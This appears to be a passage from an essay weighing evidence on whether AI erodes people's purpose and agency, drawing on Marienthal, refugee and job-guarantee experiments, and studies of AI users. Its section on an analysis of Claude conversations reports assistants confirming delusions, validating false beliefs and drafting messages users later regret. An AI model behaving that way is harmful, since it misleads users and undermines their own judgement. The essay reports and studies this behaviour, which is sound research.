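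Finally, parliament transfers all planning to a national AI system and abolishes the councils' right to take it back. The town can no longer reverse this by itself, but parliament can by repealing the law. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. The handover becomes irreversible only when nobody anywhere can restore these conditions. That might happen if parliament depended on the same AI systems for its information, its revenue and its police, and other countries couldn't help. A handover of planning can't cause this alone, so the argument for permanent disempowerment depends on losses in different institutions reinforcing each other.

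Some of the council's decisions are irreversible in a more ordinary way. If the software approves houses on the meadow, the town probably won't get the meadow back. Human councillors make mistakes like that too, and the houses don't stop the council from making the next decision itself. An irreversible decision is disempowerment only if it permanently takes away the power to decide.

### Influence and purpose

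Evidence that people have lost influence is not evidence that they have lost purpose, or the reverse. A resident who never cared about planning could be perfectly happy at the last stage, while a councillor at the first stage might cast the deciding vote on the supermarket and still see little point in his work. A survey in which nearly everyone in town called their lives meaningful wouldn't show that they could still get rid of the planning software, and records showing that councillors never overrule it wouldn't prove that anyone had less to live for. Studies of individual users measure something else. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for situational disempowerment, in which, for example, a conversation with an AI assistant leaves someone with false beliefs or leads them to act against their own values. As the study points out, this can happen to people who keep all their abilities, and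 it reveals little about their political influence or their purpose.

Incapacitation is the closest of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment to a loss of purpose, because it includes losing the capacity to build a meaningful life. But people can lose their purpose without being incapacitated if they could build such a life but see no point in trying.

Losing the power to make decisions can still cause people to lose their sense of purpose. A councillor who had served the town for thirty years might lose both on the same day. But anyone who uses the case for gradual disempowerment to argue that a loss of purpose would be catastrophic has to show that the first loss would cause the second on a very large scale. It isn't enough that powerless people might feel aimless, because most people in history had almost no say in how their countries were run, and many of them found plenty to live for.

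## Evidence from people who lost work, status or a way of life

Nobody has lived in a society where machines do all the useful work. But many people have lost a job, a respected role or the way of life they grew up with, and their experience is a partial test of the claim that AI would leave people without purpose. The test is partial because other things usually went wrong at the same time. Workers whose factory closes lose their wages along with their work, and peoples who lost their way of life often lost their land and many of their relatives too. Judging each case therefore requires estimating how much of the harm would remain if everyone were well fed and safe.

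### Marienthal

The textile mills in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed one after another between July 1929 and February 1930, and nearly everyone who worked there lost their job. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes what this did to the village, and researchers still use it as a starting point for studying life without work.

Jeřábek (1997) recounts in *Marienthal*, a history of the Marienthal research, that Paul Lazarsfeld first wanted to study how Austrian workers used the free time they had gained from shorter hours. Otto Bauer, the leader of the socialist party, angrily told him that this was absurd in a country with chronic unemployment, and that he should study the unemployed instead.

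The team spent about 120 days in the village between December 1931 and May 1932. They collected information on all 478 families, recorded 62 life histories and had dozens of households write down what they ate for a week. Every researcher also had to do something useful for the villagers, so they handed out clothes, taught sewing and gave free medical advice.

They found that people had far more time than before and did less with it. The average library user borrowed more than three books in 1929 but only 1.6 in 1931, even though loans had become free. Subscriptions to a political newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, while those to a lighter paper fell by 27%. The Social Democrats lost a third of their members, and the other parties lost a larger share. According to the psychologist Oeser, 88 of 100 men carried no watch, and people were usually late even for meals.

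Lazarsfeld later summed up a main thesis of the book as the claim that long unemployment made people apathetic, so that they stopped using even the few opportunities they still had. But the cycling club kept all its members and the cremation society gained some. Jeřábek points out that both offered practical benefits, such as bicycle insurance. People would still join a group if it saved them money, so at least part of what looked like apathy may have been an effort to save money.

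The villagers had good reason to be thrifty, because the average family lived on about a quarter of its normal income. On the day before the fortnightly benefit payment, half the schoolchildren brought either dry bread or nothing for lunch. Hunger and worry can themselves make people tired and make it hard for them to read. Lazarsfeld thought the effects of idleness were probably the most important part of the study. He contrasted Austria, where the unemployed received benefits and had nothing to do, with the United States, where they were also very poor but the government gave some of them work. But the team had no comparison group of people who were poor and busy, or idle and comfortable, so it couldn't separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. Lazarsfeld also admitted that the team probably never had good sampling procedures.

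Marie Jahoda later developed a theory of what a job provides besides money. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) quotes her list of people's needs: a structure for their time, contact with people outside their own small circle, a part in shared efforts where they feel useful, a recognised place in society, and activity. Psychologists call these the latent benefits of work, and income the manifest benefit. If Jahoda was right, a basic income would replace only the manifest benefit. But nothing on her list requires a wage. The stroke nurse's choir could provide all five if somebody organised the rehearsals and she kept going to them, whereas a job provides them whether or not she feels like it.

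Marienthal resembles the AI scenario in one important way, because a whole community lost its work at once. Only 93 of the 478 families still had a member with a job, so most of the unemployed were no worse off than their neighbours. But they were very poor, and they lived in a country where people still expected men to work.

### Work and cash in a refugee camp

Comparing people who have a job with people who receive the same money without working can separate the effects of work from those of income. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled massacres in Myanmar and had no legal right to work. At the start, 78% of them met the criteria for depression on a standard questionnaire.

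The researchers randomly assigned small areas of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering short surveys. Those in the cash group received 450 taka for the same surveys. Those in the work group also received about 450 taka, but earned it by walking around their neighbourhood four times a day and marking on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week.

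Work raised an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 points compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Depression was ten percentage points less common in the work group than in the control group. Work reduced symptoms of depression by an average of 0.24 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary), compared with 0.15 in a separate trial that gave refugee mothers a year of counselling. Life satisfaction was the only part of the index on which cash did as well as work, so a researcher who asked only about that would have missed the main benefit of having a job.

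After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. Most said they would work for nothing. Many of them then chose to work unpaid rather than take 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, for answering a short survey. Hussam and colleagues report in the abstract that 66% made this choice, but the detailed results imply about 55% of all the workers.

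This is the best evidence that work benefits people apart from the money. It is less clear that the benefit comes from a sense of purpose. The researchers had told the workers that aid organisations needed the information to provide better services, but they found little sign that serving the community made people feel better. The strongest evidence was about people's standing in their own families. Men with a job ranked themselves higher in the family than men in the control group did, while men who received only cash ranked themselves lower. Women ranked themselves higher whether they received a job or only cash. The men may have valued being the breadwinner more than having something worthwhile to do, which would make this partly a finding about identity.

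The researchers also tested other explanations. Giving workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, and people who had been especially idle before did not benefit more. But workers felt worse the longer it had been since they last worked, so having the title of employee wasn't enough on its own.

The camp resembles the AI scenario more than an ordinary town does in some ways, since few people there have jobs, aid agencies provide basic food, and the refugees have a lot of empty time. But conditions are much worse, because many of the refugees have lost relatives to violence and they can't freely leave. A job may do more for someone who has lost nearly everything than for someone who lives comfortably, has friends and a garden, and can travel. The experiment also lasted only two months, and Hussam and colleagues warn against extending the results to other settings.

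### A guaranteed job in the same village

Ninety years after the mills closed, Austria's employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. Nobody refused, though they were free to. Kasy and Lehner matched 62 of these people into similar pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months before the other. The jobs included carpentry, gardening and looking after the animals at a therapy centre. Werner V., who was 60 and had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, began archiving the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

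A survey in February 2021 compared those who had started with those still waiting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early starters scored 0.15 higher for well-being and 0.11 higher on an index of Jahoda's latent benefits and income. They also felt more recognised by other people. The effect on their sense of contributing to society, the closest measure to purpose, was 0.06 and could easily have been due to chance, as could the effects on anxiety and depression. But only about 40 people answered these questions, so the survey could have missed a real effect.

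The programme also raised people's incomes by an average of €392 a month, or 44%, so it is a much weaker test than the refugee-camp experiment of whether work helps people apart from the money. Kasy and Lehner think the extra money is unlikely to explain such large effects, partly because other studies have found that giving people cash does little for their well-being. But the index includes a measure of financial strain along with the five latent benefits, and nearly a third of the index's improvement comes from that measure. The other measures still improved by about 0.09 on average.

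While still in training, the second group also rated their social status higher than similar unemployed people in nearby towns did. The comparison is shaky, because only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey. But if it is right, the prospect of a recognised place in the village helped before they had any work to do. Part of the harm of unemployment would then come from how unemployed people think others see them, and that part might not occur in a society where nobody had a job.

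### People who stop working without hardship

Retired people are a good test of this idea, because they stop working but few people look down on them for it. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. When they retired, these people had no more to do than before, but they left a role that people disapprove of for one that people accept, and they became more satisfied with their lives.

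Retirement can also increase people's sense of purpose. *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, by the economist Stevenson, cites research in which lower-income workers reported more purpose after they retired. This fits Danaher's claim that most work is bad for the people who do it, and Lederman's suggestion that academics are unusual in loving their jobs.

Retirement still differs from what AI might bring. Retired people can feel that they have earned their rest, and they have a life's work to look back on. Many are also useful because other people work. A grandmother who collects her grandchildren from school, for example, might not be needed if their parents were at home too. Studies of people in their sixties also don't show how someone would cope with being retired at 20.

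Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives many years later, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. This is evidence against the idea that sudden wealth ruins people. It is much weaker evidence about life without work, because other research on Swedish winners shows that most kept working and cut back only a little.

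Trials that give people money without conditions have the same limitation. In the research that Kasy and Lehner summarise, cash slightly improves well-being in poorer countries, while one American trial found no improvement. Most of the studies in rich countries found that people hardly worked less. These trials therefore measure what happens when people receive more money and keep their jobs. They don't support the fear that a basic income would make people aimless, but they can't rule that out in a society without jobs.

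Money does not seem to be a reliable source of meaning. In a survey of 132 countries that Stevenson discusses, people in poor countries were more likely than those in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference disappeared once the researchers took religion into account. In Japan, a government survey asked people to rate their ikigai, or reason to get up in the morning, from 0 to 10. The ratings were only weakly linked to income, and much more closely linked to volunteering and taking part in community life. This may partly be because people who already have ikigai are more likely to volunteer. Still, the surveys suggest that wealth from AI would not by itself protect people's sense of purpose, and that people can have a strong one without a well-paid job.

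### Housewives and household machines

The closest historical case of machines taking over useful work without making people poor may be the twentieth-century home. Stevenson describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed millions of hours of heavy work that women had done by hand. Standards then rose, with cleaner houses and more elaborate meals, so women didn't immediately get more free time. In 1965, American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Much of it was no longer really necessary, and many women felt that their constant work had lost its point. In 1963, Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name".

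A washing machine changed a housewife's work much as AI could change an accountant's. Her family still had her husband's income, and she had no reason to be ashamed, but she could be busy all day and still wonder what the work was for. Stevenson expects something similar in offices, where AI may first lead employers to demand more work and higher standards, while the skills people were proud of lose their value.

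But many of these women were also unhappy because law and custom kept them out of other roles. Machines may have made this confinement easier to notice without causing it. Friedan's remedy was to open up education, public life and paid work to women, and the share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. AI, however, might take over much of the paid work that people would turn to next. A society can also provide new sources of purpose and still have a difficult few decades. Stevenson cites her earlier research with Justin Wolfers, which found that women's well-being declined in the 1970s and 1980s as their roles changed.

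### The Crow and the First Nations of British Columbia

The Crow, a Native American people of the northern plains, lost activities that had given their lives purpose and could not go back to them, whereas a housewife whose chores no longer seemed necessary could still do them. The Crow chief Plenty Coups said of the time after the buffalo disappeared and his people had moved onto a reservation, "After this nothing happened." The philosopher Jonathan Lear tries to understand this statement in *Radical Hope* (2006).

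Things did happen. The Crow farmed, raised families and argued with the government. But Lear suggests that Plenty Coups may have meant that nothing could count as an event in the old sense any more. Crow life had centred on hunting and war. A warrior could show great courage by planting a stick in the ground in battle and refusing to retreat from it. Once the wars between tribes ended, planting a stick was no longer an act of courage. Even cooking a meal lost its role in preparing people for the hunt or for battle.

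If Lear is right, people can lose the framework that gave their aims meaning, which is a deeper loss than failing to achieve them. Mathematicians who live for discovery might face something like this. But most people's lives don't depend on a single framework. AI could make discovery impossible without affecting what it means to be a good father or a loyal friend.

Lear also writes about how people might recover. Plenty Coups encouraged young Crow to get an education, and Lear calls his attitude radical hope, the hope that a good life will be possible even though one can't yet describe it. But Lear offers a philosophical reading of one man's words, and doesn't measure how the Crow felt. The Crow had also lost most of their land, suffered epidemics and come under a government that suppressed their ceremonies, any of which could make a people despair. Someone who loses her work to AI but still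 has her rent paid has not suffered anything comparable to these losses.

In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide rates in First Nations communities across British Columbia. Many communities had no youth suicides during the study period, while a minority had extremely high rates. Rates tended to be lower in communities that had more of six signs of what they called cultural continuity, including self-government, efforts to regain traditional lands, and local control of schools and health services.

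All these communities had been through colonisation, and in many the state had taken children away to residential schools, where abuse was common. Yet their young people fared very differently, which an average for the whole province would have hidden. The effects of losing a way of life evidently vary, and may depend a great deal on what a community controls afterwards.

The study can't prove this, since communities that had suffered less may have found it easier to set up their own schools and governments. Many of the communities are also small, so a few years without a suicide may partly be luck. Most of the six signs measure whether people run their own institutions, so the study is better evidence about agency than about purpose. It gives some support to the idea that people who keep control of their institutions cope better with other losses. If so, even someone who cares mainly about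 purpose has a reason to worry about gradual disempowerment.

### Go and chess

Go players have lost something much smaller, but they lost it to AI and without violence or poverty. Lee Sedol's retirement is the best-known reaction. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied how other players responded in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), using a strong Go program to judge several million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's victories. Players also tried more moves nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

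After a machine surpassed them, professionals kept playing, studied its games and improved. But the study measured how well they played, and a player can get better while enjoying the game less. Professionals now spend much of their time studying with AI programs, and some complain that everyone's openings look alike. Someone who loved Go because she could develop her own style may feel that she is now memorising somebody else's. Move records can't show whether this outweighs the pleasure of understanding the game better, so we would have to ask the players. Lee himself went on to design board games.

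Chess has stayed popular, which is good evidence that an activity doesn't become pointless just because machines are better at it. But chess has protections that most work lacks. Tournaments forbid players to consult a computer, spectators want to watch people, and nobody needs the result of a game for any other purpose. A patient with a rare disease, by contrast, needs the right diagnosis and may not mind who makes it. Chess therefore shows what could happen to activities that people value because humans do them, but it is weak evidence about what happens when people lose the chance to be useful. Chess also has few professionals, and they live among people with ordinary jobs. A discouraged player can become a teacher or a programmer, as long as there is still demand for them.

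### How severe the loss might be

Marienthal gives a rough idea of how many people would suffer a crushing loss and how many an endurable one. According to Oeser, the researchers judged 23% of the families to be unbroken, though some of these were in despair. Another 69% were resigned, and 8% were broken, meaning they had stopped looking after their children or keeping up appearances. Even in Marienthal, the share of severely harmed families falls just short of Grey and Segerie's 10% threshold if only the broken families count, but it is far above the threshold if the resigned families count too. The resigned families had stopped making plans for the future, but many villagers still tried to give their children a chance in life. Whether that counts as a crushing loss is partly a moral question. The percentages are also uncertain, since Lazarsfeld admitted that the team had relied on intuition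 to draw up its categories.

These percentages include the effects of hunger, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a rich society with AI. Some of the misery of unemployed people comes from poverty and some from stigma, though people in this debate often treat all of it as a loss of purpose. Andrew Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that unemployed people in Britain felt less bad when more of the people around them were unemployed too. The refugee-camp experiment removes the effect of income, but the men's lower opinion of themselves when they received only cash suggests that stigma still affects its results. The cash group also gained about as much life satisfaction as the workers did, which matters for anyone converting such results into WELLBYs, a measure based on life satisfaction.

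A whole society also wouldn't necessarily react as a minority within a working society does, and assuming it would can make the danger look greater or smaller than it is. An unemployed man whose friends all have jobs has nobody to go fishing with on a weekday, and he may dread being asked what he does. He might be much happier if everyone else were free too. A retired man, by contrast, benefits from other people being busy. His bus runs, his club has a treasurer and his daughter needs help with the children. He might be less happy if everyone else stopped working. But having company in idleness isn't always enough. Nearly everyone in Marienthal was out of work, and the library still lost its readers.

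On this evidence, losing work can seriously harm people even if they keep their income, at least when they have little else. There is no good evidence that most people would find life without work unbearable if they were prosperous, safe and respected, and the experience of retired people suggests that many would do well. A pessimist can fairly reply that in nearly all these cases somebody still needed work that people could do. Housewives found jobs, young Crow went to school to learn new occupations, and most of the unemployed in Gramatneusiedl accepted work that the municipality wanted done. None of the cases shows how people would live if machines could do that work too and everyone knew that they could.

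## Evidence from people who use AI now

Like the mill workers and lottery winners, people who use AI today live among others whose work is still needed. But they rely on AI itself, which the earlier groups did not, and many of them still have a job and an income. If relying on AI weakens people's judgement, skills or motivation, some sign of it should already be visible.

### What people let Claude decide

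In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, she might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about wildlife than she really does, or write a public comment in her name that misstates her opinion.

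A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking the assistant whether to send a message now is a mild case of potential action distortion. The mother who sends her teenage son whatever the assistant suggests would probably count as moderate, and as severe if she also let it make her decisions about money, work and health. For reality distortion, an assistant that fails to correct a wrong statistic is a mild case, and one that confirms a delusion about a government plot is severe. For value judgements, the scale runs from occasionally asking the assistant's opinion to trusting only its moral guidance.

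High potential doesn't have to lead to harm. Under this definition, the mother isn't disempowered if the assistant's replies to the son are what she would have wanted to say. Krook's benevolent AI, which makes everyone's decisions well, would score high on potential but might never disempower anyone in this sense.

A small AI model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger Claude model rated the remaining 110,000 or so. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A model that answered "mild" every time would also be within one level of everything except severe, so the 96% figure is less impressive than it looks. A check of 50 conversations also can't reveal small error rates, which matter a great deal when looking for something rare. If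 the model wrongly rated one in a hundred of the 110,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would make up about 0.07% of all the conversations.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, making it the most common kind of severe potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

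The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most gave no sign of regret. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner or relative a message the AI had written and then feeling that it wasn't really from them. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the assistant.

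The researchers imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. Thresholds for catastrophe, however, are usually set in numbers of people, not conversations. If the risk were the same for everybody, someone who has 300 conversations a year would have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one such conversation that year. If a few troubled people had most of these conversations, nearly everyone else would have none. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it looks at each conversation separately.

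The problem seems to have grown. The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly from around June, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released new models shortly before June, but the rise was gradual and has other plausible explanations. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have become rarer as the models made fewer of them, which would make other conversations a larger share of those rated.

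Users rated the flagged conversations more favorably than average, except those in which they had already acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs were still more satisfied than average. Training models to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a model like those developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. Picking the answers it ranked highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so this sort of training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't fix it.

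All these figures come from one company's product, and another assistant might have different faults and users. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had ties to both the company and the theory that AI disempowers people. The researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants.

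### AI companions

Some of the same conversations are relevant to identity. The researchers rated people's emotional attachment to Claude, and their example of a severe case is a user who says "I don't know who I am without you". To protect people's privacy, an AI model summarized such conversations. The summaries describe users who treat the assistant as a spouse, keep records of their anniversaries and call it their only reason for existing. The most common roles for the assistant were substitute therapist and romantic partner.

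It is hard to know what such a person has lost. If she gave up friends and plans for the chatbot, her life has probably become worse. If she had neither, the chatbot may have given her a sense of purpose, which would be a gain on a subjective theory of meaning. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user had no other support or had rejected it. But a single transcript doesn't show whether the user withdrew from others because of the AI or turned to the AI because she was already alone.

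Random assignment can help with this, because it makes lonely people equally likely to end up in either group. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, by Hannah Kirk and colleagues and by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, both from 2025. Neither found a clear long-term benefit for people's well-being or social lives. According to the title of Luettgau's paper, people "readily follow" the personal advice they get. The lack of a clear benefit counts against the hope that AI companions will make up for a loss of purpose, but it isn't evidence of harm. Research on posts in online forums for people with AI partners is more vivid but harder to generalise from, since the people who post are likely to be unusually devoted or unusually upset.

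### Skills and critical thinking

Losing a skill isn't always disempowering. People who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. The loss matters for agency when people need the skill to understand their situation or act on their values, and for identity when the skill is part of how they see themselves.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI hinders learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none had used before. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, a large effect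 that would be unlikely to arise by chance. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest, averaging 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been more eager to learn. People with and without AI both said they enjoyed the tasks. The experiment shows that AI can reduce learning over about an hour, but gives no sign that the programmers found the work less worthwhile.

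Experienced people may be affected too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

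Nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or not, so something else that changed that winter may explain the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not fall. It also seems unlikely that doctors with an average of 28 years' experience forgot in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing things out, which would be easier to reverse.

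*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's result a "reassuring signal". Even if the Polish result holds up and doctors become more dependent on AI, their patients might still be safer overall as long as the software works. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points while it was on.

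The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. Shen and Tamkin mention a survey by Michael Gerlich in which people who often used AI scored worse on critical thinking, and another by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used it. Neither survey can show that AI was the cause, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. People can also make less effort without thinking badly, as they do when they use a calculator.

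*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a more recent experiment, tested reasoning directly. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking for simulated AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of those who did may have been struggling anyway, though the researchers can check this against how they did on the first puzzles.

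The longest record comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It identifies a pattern in their practice records that seems to reflect AI use. Among most users, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. This wasn't true among users who had qualified for elite contests, where AI is forbidden, and some of the elite users whose practice shifted most towards the pattern did better in contests without AI. One explanation is that elite programmers use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising. But these are correlations, and people who reach elite contests differ from other programmers in many ways.

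This gives some support to Krook's prediction that people's judgement will get worse from lack of practice. It also suggests that the loss isn't automatic, because people who want to learn can use the same tools and still make the effort.

### Motivation and job satisfaction

Motivation is closer to purpose than skill is. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did short professional tasks with AI, such as drafting a performance review or a welcoming email, and then did a different task alone. Their work was better with the AI, but the improvement didn't carry over to the task they did alone. During that task they felt more in control, but they were more bored and had less intrinsic motivation, which means wanting to do a task for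 its own sake.

The drop in motivation came when people stopped using AI. AI may have damaged their motivation, or the work may just have seemed duller by contrast, as walking to work can the day after a friend gives you a lift. Caring less about the next email is also much less serious than having nothing to live for. The drop would be evidence about purpose only if it lasted for months and spread to activities that people had cared about before.

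*Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, by contrast, cites reviews and experiments in which students who learned with AI were more motivated than those taught conventionally. The AI may have motivated students by making hard material manageable, whereas most people asked to write an email in an experiment already know how. The effect might also come from novelty, in which case it would wear off.

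How people divide the work with AI also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that writers can be less satisfied and produce worse work when they are only passive in the early creative stages, and that the better writers may suffer more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results. One would expect this from Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement. The nurse who follows the software's instructions would be worse off than a colleague who uses it to inform her own decisions, even though both work with AI all day.

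In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked for the withdrawal of a paper that had seemed, for several months, to be the best evidence on this question. MIT said it had no confidence in where the data came from or in the truth of the research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in late 2024 by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that a large company had introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order. The tool supposedly led to many more discoveries, but 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work, mainly because it had become less creative and made less use of their skills. This was almost exactly what people worried about purpose had predicted, and it apparently came from a well-designed study of highly skilled workers. Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers reported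 it.

Because the paper was withdrawn, its 82% figure is not evidence either way about whether AI changes scientists' satisfaction. Anyone who became more worried about purpose because of the paper should return to their earlier level of concern. That is hard to do, because the story of a talented scientist who ends up checking a machine's ideas is easy to remember and still sounds plausible. Few people outside the company could have checked the data, and the result confirmed what many readers already believed. Both are good reasons to wait for a second study before relying on a striking result.

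### Whether these harms can be measured

Researchers can measure lost skill fairly well by testing people without AI before and after they use it. False beliefs and regretted actions are harder to measure because researchers usually see only the conversation. Researchers could also measure whether people feel that their lives have a purpose, but none of these experiments did. They can't settle by measurement whether a life is meaningful on an objective theory, but they can record relevant facts, such as whether anybody still relies on the person.

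The most direct way to find out whether people have a sense of purpose is a questionnaire. In the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which psychologists often use, people rate how far they agree with ten statements, including "My life has a clear sense of purpose". It scores having meaning separately from searching for it. This helps because someone who has just lost a purpose might score low on having meaning and high on searching for it. The main difficulty is that people's standards change. A man who runs a school might give his life six out of seven, then give it the same score ten years after retiring, when he spends his days gardening. He may have found something just as good, or he may have come to expect less, and the score can't distinguish the two. A questionnaire also can't detect a mistaken sense of purpose. Peer, the character in Greg Egan's novel Permutation City who programs himself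 to love carving table legs, would get the highest score.

Behaviour is harder to fake than survey answers and doesn't depend on how people interpret a scale. The refugees who chose to work for nothing rather than take money for a survey showed how much they valued the work more convincingly than a rating could have. Researchers could also use time diaries, volunteering records and library loans. But the same behaviour can have several causes. Marienthal's cycling club kept its members partly because it offered insurance, and someone who stops volunteering may be depressed, in love or looking after a sick parent, so behaviour is most informative when researchers also know what the person was trying to do.

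Conversation analysis covers far more people than either of the other methods and records what they say when no researcher is asking. It is useful for finding harms that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, such as regret about sending a message that wasn't in one's own words. But it is a poor measure of purpose, because it leaves out people who don't use AI, and those who do tend to talk to an assistant about their problems. For example, a woman who happily spends her evenings restoring a boat might ask Claude only about her divorce.

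*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar problem with measuring skills. Companies' usage data cover millions of people but mostly show them using abilities they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are acquiring new abilities, but only in small groups. Neither shows what is happening to learning across a whole society, and the paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding it. Evidence about purpose has the same limits, and it includes hardly any controlled experiments.

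So far, these studies address only part of what Sienicki and Sienicki want an argument for catastrophic risk to specify. They provide some evidence about what the harm is and how it might spread, but almost none about an endpoint, the barriers or the chances of recovery.

### A study that would track purpose

Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to find out whether AI affects purpose. *Evolution of University Students’ AI Dependency and Creativity*, a study in China, surveyed students in four waves but used a different sample each time. Its results can show how the student population changed, but not whether the students who came to depend on AI were the ones who changed.

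Researchers could work with employers that plan to introduce AI, randomly choosing half of the participating offices to receive the tools immediately and half to wait two years as a comparison group, much as Kasy and Lehner did with the job guarantee. They would follow everyone for at least five years, including people who resign or lose their jobs, since they may suffer most. Because offices don't represent a whole society, the study would also follow people in the same towns whose work AI has hardly touched, such as roofers, as well as some students and retired people. These groups would differ from the office workers in many ways, so researchers would compare how much each group changed from its own starting point.

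At the start, participants would name their most important aims and explain why they mattered. Every six months, researchers would ask which aims they still pursued, what had replaced the others, and whether their pursuits seemed worth the effort. These questions would catch a case like that of the retired teacher, whose general satisfaction might hardly change when the letters stopped. Participants would also fill in the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, keep a diary of how they spent one week, and take a yearly skills test without AI. Records of pay and hours would help distinguish a loss of purpose from a loss of income. Volunteers could also share their conversations with AI.

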